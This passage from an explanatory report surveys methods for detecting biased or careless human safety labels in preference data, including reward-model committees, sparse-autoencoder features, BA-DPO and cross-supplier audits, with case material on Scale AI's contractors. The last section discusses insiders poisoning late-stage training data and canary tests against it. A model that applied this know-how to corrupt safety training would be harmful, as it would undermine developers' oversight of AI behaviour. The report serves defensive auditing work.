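Influence scores might also help an honest annotator who weighs the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who labelled 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both judged replies by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted these criteria differently. The researchers used Alice's labels as the trusted set and estimated new weights for Bob from his most and least harmful labels. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage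 points from about 73%. Fitting a readable model to each annotator's labels has a similar aim. The simulation assumed that Alice and Bob would score each reply identically on all four criteria, but real annotators may disagree about those scores too.

### Votes from a committee of reward models

An earlier approach needs neither annotator identities nor a trusted set. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) took eight reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public test, and had each choose between the replies in every Anthropic-HH comparison. For each comparison, they counted how many models agreed with the human label.

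| Models agreeing with the human label | Harmlessness comparisons | Helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% |
| All 8 | 22.3% | 42.4% |

A majority of the models disagreed with 39% of the harmlessness labels, compared with 21% of the helpfulness labels. To find out why, Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 160 comparisons and explain their choices. Unlike the original annotators, these people could answer that both replies were good or both were bad.

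The researchers examined the labels that all eight models and at least two of the three reviewers had rejected. They classed 64% of these as plain mistakes. Elsewhere, people disagreed because the question was a matter of taste, they valued different qualities, or they set different thresholds for the same quality. In other comparisons, both replies were harmful, or both were irrelevant or false. Pairs like these were common in the harmlessness data, which helps explain why the models disagreed more there. An annotator who must choose between two sets of harmful instructions may pick one at random, and the resulting label isn't evidence of bias.

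Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the data. They reversed every label that all eight models disputed and removed the harmlessness comparisons where only one to three models agreed with the label. They kept the rest, including most matters of taste. A chatbot trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time against one trained on the original data. GPT-4o judged the responses to only 100 prompts, and the test didn't measure safety separately.

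The committee of reward models could expose a narrow bias if its members judge the target class correctly. But they have learned general preferences, not the buyer's policy, and their votes may not be independent because reward models often learn from the same datasets, such as UltraFeedback. Choosing known-answer items by a reward model's confidence carries a similar risk.

The cleaning rule also has a drawback for safety work, since it discards nearly a third of the harmlessness comparisons, some of which may be difficult cases that the annotators got right. Yeh and colleagues suggest a gentler use of the votes during labelling. Annotators could recheck any label that conflicts with every model's vote, and the buyer could assign more people to comparisons where the votes are split. If the buyer knows who gave each label, it can also look for annotators whose labels conflict with the committee's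 votes far more often than their colleagues' labels in the same class.

### Safety features inside a reward model

Shi and colleagues looked inside a reward model to find what it responded to, whereas a committee shows only how each model votes. They trained two small models, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix.

Shi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. It had 16,384 features, only 64 of which could be active at a time. The researchers looked for features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected replies. GPT-4o then rated how relevant these were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating. One responds to refusals to help with illegal acts, for example, and another to hacking and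 data theft.

Some evidence suggests that such features affect the scores rather than merely correlate with them. When the researchers multiplied the activity of one refusal-related feature by five, the preferred replies in 20 safety comparisons gained an average of 1.04 points, compared with 0.02 in 20 ordinary chats.

The method scores each reply by adding up the activity of the features associated with safe replies, subtracting that of the features associated with unsafe ones, and adjusting for length. The comparison's score is the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's. A low score means the label favours the reply that looks less safe. Shi and colleagues removed the comparisons with the lowest scores and retrained the reward model. The table gives safety scores on RewardBench after removing 4% of the data.

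| Reward model | Nothing removed | Random removal | Removal by the model's own reward scores | Removal by safety features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.30 | 92.97 | 92.84 | 94.20 |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.86 | 94.32 | 94.46 | 96.46 |

The gains are modest and depend on the settings. The researchers tried five removal levels between 2% and 10%, and 4% gave the best result for both models. For the smaller model, they also tried 11 other configurations at the same removal level, such as reading a different layer or using fewer features. These scored between 91.76 and 93.92, and three scored lower than the model with no cleaning.

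The researchers don't report how many of the removed labels were wrong, but their examples include both wrong and correct labels. One label, with a score of −2.28, rated advice on misusing someone's personal information above a reply that discouraged it, which is wrong by any ordinary safety policy. Another, with a score of −1.39, concerned the question "How can I poison the atmosphere in a story?" It correctly rated writing advice above a refusal that treated the question as being about real poison. Removing many labels like this one could teach a model to refuse harmless questions.

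This method does not need a trusted set, because its features come from a reward model trained on the same labels. It should be able to detect a lone biased annotator, whose few extra errors would hardly change what the reward model learned, so their labels could still stand out. But if a few specialists labelled the whole class and shared the bias, the model would learn it from them. The method would also need a feature that responds to the target class, because a general feature for illegal activity might miss leniency that covers only printed guns.

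### A bias estimate for each annotator

The three methods so far clean the labels and then retrain the model. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, September 2026) instead estimates the bias while the model trains. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, using the change in the chatbot's own probabilities as the reward.

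The buyer declares an attribute of the replies that shouldn't affect the choice, such as length. Each annotator gets a number for how strongly they favour it. The probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where

x = quality of A − quality of B + annotator's bias × d

and d is 1 if only A has the attribute, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. When an annotator's known leaning already explains a choice, the chatbot learns less from it. It learns more when someone chooses against their leaning.

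Ferrara and colleagues first signed replies from UltraFeedback with names that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators, most of them biased towards certain names, then chose between the replies. A second test used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators, who tended to favour longer answers. The table shows how often the chatbot signed with each kind of name and the average length of its answers in tokens (words or pieces of words).

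| Measure and model size | Before training | Ordinary DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, 0.5 billion parameters | 50% | 96% | 54–55% |
| Woman's name, 8 billion | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Black-coded name, 0.5 billion | 52% | 99% | 60–61% |
| Black-coded name, 8 billion | 52% | 99% | 55–56% |
| Answer length, 0.5 billion | 289 | 385 | 335–341 |
| Answer length, 8 billion | 310 | 378 | 344–347 |

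The method removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names and about half of the added length. Longer answers are sometimes better, so nobody knows how much of that length it should have removed.

The individual estimates were also accurate in the simulation, where their correlation with the biases the researchers had planted was 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. That was a favourable test, because the simulated annotators chose replies by the same formula that the method fits. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a buyer could use such estimates to flag biased annotators during labelling, but they haven't tested this.

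They also prove that the labels can't determine the overall level of bias. Suppose three annotators have biases of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 towards replies that comply with a request, and compliance adds nothing to a reply's quality. These annotators will choose each reply with the same probabilities as annotators with biases of 0, 0 and 1.5 would if compliance added 0.5. In both cases, the third annotator's bias exceeds the others' by 1.5. But the buyer can't tell from the labels whether the first two are biased, because adding the same amount to everyone's bias and subtracting it from the value of compliance changes nothing the buyer can observe.

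The buyer has to determine that level some other way. By default, the method keeps the attribute about as common as it was before training, so any leaning the chatbot already had will remain. The buyer can instead set a target, such as equal use of men's and women's names. Ferrara and colleagues also suggest estimating the level from a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased, which would again require a trusted set. To detect a narrow bias shared by all the annotators, that set would have to include the target class.

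Even comparing annotators with one another requires overlap in the reply pairs they label, either directly or through other annotators. In those shared pairs, one reply must have the attribute and the other must lack it. If the supplier sends the target class to a separate team of specialists, the buyer can compare the specialists with one another but not with the rest of the workforce.

The method corrects only for attributes that the buyer declares. Suppose every comparison in the example contract set a compliant reply against a refusal, and the policy always favoured the refusal. If the buyer declared compliance in general, the biased annotator's estimate would exceed an ordinary annotator's by only about 0.16, because the annotator is biased in only one of the 50 classes. Declaring compliance in the target class instead would raise the difference to 2.74, the same leniency measured with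 the Rasch model. A buyer who didn't know the target class would have to declare 50 attributes and make 10,000 estimates, and so would need a strict threshold for flagging anyone.

Ferrara and colleagues also tested a pooled version that estimates one average bias for all annotators and doesn't require their identities. It corrected the chatbot about as well as the individual version, because a chatbot has no information about who gave each label and can learn only what the annotators have in common. The pooled version also lacks this information, so it can't identify a lone biased annotator. One person with a bias of 2.74 among 200 raises the average by only about 0.014.

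The individual version creates a record of each annotator's apparent prejudices. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating the annotator identifiers and the per-person estimates as personal data. An estimate that someone favours answers signed with white-sounding names might be wrong, and it could harm that person if it reached a supplier or a future employer. A buyer who only wants to protect the chatbot from a shared bias can use the pooled version and avoid keeping such records.

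## Checking a whole supplier, and the case of Scale AI's work for Google

When a supplier's whole workforce shares a bias, no annotator stands out from the others. The buyer then needs an outside standard, because the supplier's own quality checks may share the bias or fail altogether. The best-documented failure of such checks occurred in Scale AI's work for Google, although that case involved careless work and unqualified annotators rather than a safety bias.

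### Spam in the Bulba Experts programme

In June 2025, Inc. published a report by Sam Blum on internal documents from Scale AI. According to Techmeme's summary, *Internal docs*, the documents showed that unqualified contractors had submitted large amounts of poor work for Scale's efforts to train Google's Gemini models. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes Blum's findings in more detail. The programme, called Bulba Experts, was meant to be staffed by experts in the relevant fields. Instead, between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models, and many of them still got paid.

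Scale seems not to have checked who was joining. A former queue manager at Remotasks, one of Scale's platforms, told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but Scale verified nothing. The manager also recalled that the team assigning contributors sent 800 spammers into one group, where they spammed every task. There were too few reviewers to track them down, and some of those who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from.

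Scale also tried cruder measures. Memos told staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT. Neither measure tests whether the work is right. A country ban excludes careful people along with careless ones, and people can evade it with a VPN. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that internal rules for contractors on OpenAI projects forbid reviewers from using AI-detection tools because the tools are unreliable.

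Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed clear safeguards that removed spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true if contributors submitted a great deal of spam and Scale filtered out most of it. Neither Scale's statement nor Landymore's account gives an error rate for the work Google received. Google could have measured that rate by relabelling a sample.

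A buyer should also keep its own quality records, because a relationship with a supplier can end suddenly. Google cut ties with Scale after Meta bought 49% of the company for $14 billion. OpenAI was also phasing out its work with Scale within days of the investment (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

### Deliberately bad labels

The Bulba contributors apparently wanted money for little effort. There seems to be no publicly documented case of annotators deliberately biasing a class of safety labels. The closest is the account of an anonymous contractor who had trained models for several companies. The contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training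 Work* has a longer version of the quotation, in which the contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating results too.

This is one person's unverified account, and it concerns responses in general. Someone who chose at random half the time and picked the worse response the other half would be right on only 25% of clear-cut pairs, and would soon fail any set of known-answer items. Someone who did this only on weapons questions could pass most such sets. A buyer that tests only overall quality would seldom discover bias confined to one topic, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that deliberate bias is rare.

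### Why a supplier's own checks can miss a shared bias

Suppose a supplier's training session wrongly teaches that instructions for making weapons are acceptable in fiction. If the reviewers attended the session too, they will approve the wrong labels and send back the right ones. If the supplier also ties pay to agreement, annotators who follow the developer's policy will earn less, which is the incentive that Della Penna and Reid warned about. The supplier's reports will show high agreement and few rejected labels.

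The mistake could also start in the written instructions. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes a Business Insider investigation of 85 documents, totalling thousands of pages, that Scale kept in public Google Docs. They included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Anyone with the link could open the documents, and some were editable. If a labelling manual was among the editable ones, an outsider could have biased a whole project by changing a sentence. No such tampering is known, but a buyer can guard against it by publishing the policy on its own site and regularly comparing it with the version annotators see.

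Annotators who secretly use the same chatbot will also share its mistakes. One contractor told Cox that colleagues used AI "all the time" and often lost their jobs for it. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Under their rules, they must judge the overall pattern and must not tell annotators what raised suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

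Most of those signs appear only in written work. A "safe" or "unsafe" label has no punctuation to inspect, so speed is the only sign left, and an annotator can hide it by waiting before submitting. The buyer could instead have several popular chatbots label the same items and check whether an annotator's mistakes match one chatbot's mistakes unusually often.

### Accounts worked by someone else

Every method that groups labels by annotator assumes that one account belongs to one person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market that breaks this assumption. Outlier, a Scale platform, pays more in rich countries than in poor ones, so people in Kenya, India and elsewhere buy or rent accounts registered in Europe and North America. The account's owner and the person who does the work split the pay. Facebook groups also advertise accounts for CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific.

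AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a Spanish resident and a Romanian account owner. A man with a Kenyan phone number tried to open an Outlier account using the Spanish resident's phone number and identity papers. He planned to connect through a residential proxy, which routes traffic through a home internet address and is harder to spot than a VPN. He said he got ten working accounts a day. Another man, who claimed to manage a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These claims came from people selling a service, and some sellers were frauds. One took $100 from the reporters, demanded $50 more and never provided an account.

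Even a few shared accounts can hide a bias. If three people work equally on one account in the example contract and only one has the narrow bias, the account's error rate in the target class is about 18% instead of 45%. The strict test with 21 known-answer items catches the biased annotator 80% of the time on an account of their own, but it would flag this shared account only about 3% of the time.

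Someone who controls many accounts causes the opposite problem, because one judgement looks like several independent ones. If a team ran 40 of the contract's 200 accounts and all its members followed the same rule, it would supply at least three of the five labels, and so decide the majority vote, on about 6% of items. Dismissing one of its accounts would achieve little if the team could buy another.

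Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that all contributors must pass an identity check and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud, but it did not directly answer whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. A data worker in Germany thought the company had recently become much stricter. Stricter checks also burden honest workers. The privacy group noyb has filed complaints in four European countries, alleging that Outlier illegally monitors more than 900,000 freelancers. In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, Scale calls the complaints unfounded and says contributors opt into the tool that records their screen activity on certain projects.

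### Working conditions as a possible cause

People at one supplier also share deadlines, managers and exposure to disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged strain changes which replies annotators prefer. They expect strained annotators to favour replies that validate a distressed user immediately and redirect them later. They predict that models trained on these preferences would lean towards emotional support over a standard safety refusal when a message is ambiguous, such as one that mentions suicidal thoughts. If this is right, a whole workforce could acquire a narrow bias without anyone intending it.

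Nobody has tested this hypothesis. The paper sets out five predictions, an audit procedure and a plan for a pilot study, but reports no results. Its evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it acknowledges little direct evidence about preference labelling. The hypothesis could still apply there if the same people do both kinds of work, or if the preference tasks include material about abuse and self-harm.

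Some raters do describe severe strain. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes the Guardian's account of Sawyer, who rated Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic. She completed dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each, and says the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks. In their report on US data workers, AWU-CWA and TechEquity also list time pressure and unclear evaluation standards among the problems. These accounts make it plausible that strain causes bias, but they don't show that anyone's labels changed.

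Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use arithmetic to explain why a large workforce would not cancel the effect. Suppose annotators under strain give 20% of the labels, and strain raises their chance of preferring a certain kind of reply by 15 percentage points. The average chance across all labels then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points, however many annotators take part.

Hiring more people from the same supplier also adds less information than it appears to. If labels within a group are correlated, the number of labels overstates the number of independent opinions by a factor called the design effect:

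design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation

If annotators work in groups of 200, each gives one label, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9. A thousand annotators then provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators.

A small shift can also grow in training. If the preference for one reply moves from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits it exactly scores that reply about 0.12 points above the alternative. In an idealised calculation, training the chatbot on those scores multiplies the odds of that reply over the alternative by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that the size of the effect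 in real systems is unknown.

Outsiders can test some of the predictions by comparing finished chatbots, but they can't easily isolate the cause. For example, a chatbot may sound warm because its developer wanted it to. A buyer that knows who gave each label, and when, can test the hypothesis more directly. It could randomly assign the same mild items to the beginning or end of annotators' shifts, then compare the labels class by class. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after the buyer accounted for changes in topic, instructions and the model that wrote the replies.

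### Sending the same items to two suppliers

A buyer can look for supplier-wide bias by giving the same items and the same written policy to two suppliers. The buyer should pick the items at random from each class, mix them unmarked into both suppliers' ordinary work, and not tell either supplier which items they share. Otherwise one supplier might get harder items than the other, or assign its best people to the comparison. Large developers often already have a second supplier. Google, for example, has used GlobalLogic, Accenture and Appen for rating.

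The comparison has to be made within each class. Suppose all 200 annotators in the example contract have the narrow bias, and a second supplier's annotators are all ordinary. The first supplier's overall error rate is 5.8% and the second's is 5%, but in the target class the rates are 45% and 5%. The number of items that both suppliers must label is

n ≥ ((z₁ × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))) ÷ (p₂ − p₁))²

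where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.842. The value of z₁ is higher than in the earlier formula for one annotator because either supplier could be the biased one. In the target class, the calculation is

n ≥ ((1.96 × 0.612 + 0.842 × 0.543) ÷ 0.40)² ≈ 17.2

so 18 items are enough. The formula is slightly optimistic for such a small sample, and an exact test needs about 20. Comparing overall error rates would take about 12,500 items from each supplier.

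The buyer doesn't need the correct answers to run this comparison. If every item in a class is unsafe, the difference between the shares that the two suppliers label unsafe equals the difference between their error rates. But this doesn't show which supplier is wrong, so experts have to settle the disagreements. With 18 items, there would be about eight disagreements.

A bias that affects only part of the workforce is much harder to find. If a tenth of the first supplier's annotators have it, the error rate in the target class is 9%, and the buyer needs about 640 items from each supplier to detect it. Those 20 annotators would still add about 800 wrong labels to the target class.

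The table gives the sample sizes for this comparison and for checking one supplier against known or expert answers. When the buyer tests all 50 classes, the Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below about 5%.

| Test | Whole supplier biased | A tenth of its annotators biased |
|---|---|---|
| Two suppliers, overall error rates | 12,500 items from each | 1.2 million from each |
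| Two suppliers, one suspected class | 18 from each | 640 from each |
| Two suppliers, all 50 classes | about 40 per class from each | about 1,390 per class from each |
| Correct answers, one suspected class | 6 | about 225 |
| Correct answers, all 50 classes | 14 per class | about 520 per class |

These numbers are right only if the labels are independent, and they aren't independent if a few annotators label most of the test items. When a tenth of the workforce is biased, the same annotator's labels on two items in the target class have a correlation of about 0.18. If each annotator labels ten of the shared items, the design effect is about 2.6 for the biased supplier. The ordinary supplier's labels don't cluster in this way, so the number needed from each supplier rises by less than that, from 640 to about 1,270.

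Clustering is worst when the supplier uses a small team. If 20 randomly chosen annotators labelled all 640 items, the team would have an 11% chance of including none of the 20 biased people, and adding more items would not change that. The buyer should therefore ask the supplier to spread the shared items across as many annotators as possible, and check the account numbers to confirm that it did.

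Two suppliers can still have the same bias. The developer's policy may mislead both, or both may use the same chatbot. AlgorithmWatch found groups that traded accounts on several platforms, so the suppliers may even use some of the same people. Agreement between two suppliers is reassuring only if their annotators, training and tools are separate.

### Blind relabelling by in-house experts

Comparing labels with correct answers can reveal a bias that both suppliers share. The buyer can include items whose correct answers only it knows, or have its own experts relabel finished work. The statistics are the same either way. The buyer checks 14 items from each class, or 700 in all, and flags any class with at least five errors. If the whole supplier is biased, this catches the bias 83% of the time.

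These 14 items can come from 14 different annotators, so the buyer doesn't need a large sample from any one of them. The total of 700 items is also less than the 1,050 per annotator in the strictest test of individuals, because the buyer makes only 50 comparisons and draws conclusions about the supplier as a whole.

For relabelling, the buyer samples delivered items and removes the labels, account numbers and supplier's name before the experts see them. An expert who sees that an item is already marked safe may be inclined to agree, especially in a close case. Mixing in items from another supplier also makes it harder to guess whose work is under review.

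Two experts should label each item independently, and a third should settle their disagreements. Otherwise the experts' mistakes will make small differences harder to detect. If the experts mislabel 5% of items, they will disagree with 9.5% of an ordinary supplier's labels in the target class, and with 13.1% if a tenth of the supplier's annotators are biased. The buyer would then need about 450 items to detect the bias in a suspected class, twice the number in the table.

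The experts also need to be independent of the people who trained the supplier. If the developer's trainer taught the supplier a mistaken reading of the policy and then relabelled the sample, the two sets of labels would match because both would contain the same mistake. As with known-answer items, the experts should cite the sentence of the policy that decides each disputed case, and the buyer shouldn't blame the supplier for cases that no sentence settles.

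### What data auditing can add

Relabelling tests whether the labels are right, and a record of their origin can help the buyer trace a problem. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report published in June, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend that developers give extra scrutiny to data from outside sources, and they name Scale AI as an example. They call for research into how suppliers could prove that nobody has tampered with their data, perhaps with auditable chain-of-custody records or cryptographic guarantees. They also recommend storing datasets so that nobody can change them secretly, logging every change, and requiring more than one person to approve each change in advance.

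Banerjee and Aarne say there is little official guidance on this problem. RAND, a US research organisation, has published a framework for protecting models from theft, but they found no equivalent for protecting models and their training data from tampering. They recommend that NIST write voluntary standards.

The report is mainly about attackers who plant hidden behaviour in a model. It argues that poisoning preference labels and other data used late in training usually requires insider access, and says developers probably vet this data less rigorously than text from the public internet. A contracted annotator already has the access needed to submit false labels.

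Provenance records would help after a buyer had found a bias. If the records linked each label to an account, a training session and a version of the instructions, the buyer could see whether the errors began when the instructions changed. But even a perfect record can't show that a label is correct or identify the person behind a rented account.

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend canary testing, in which a developer plants known malicious samples to check whether its data filters catch them. A buyer could test a supplier's reviewers similarly, by submitting deliberately wrong labels through an annotator account it controls. If it marked 20 unsafe items from the target class as safe, ordinary reviewers, with the usual 5% error rate, would let about one through, while reviewers who shared the narrow bias would let through about nine. The buyer would have to remove the planted labels before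 training.

Banerjee and Aarne call data auditing "significantly underdeveloped". In one attack they cite, a language model failed to filter out poisoned training data even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. A wrong safety label is easier to recognise than such poisoned data because an expert can compare the labelled item with the policy.
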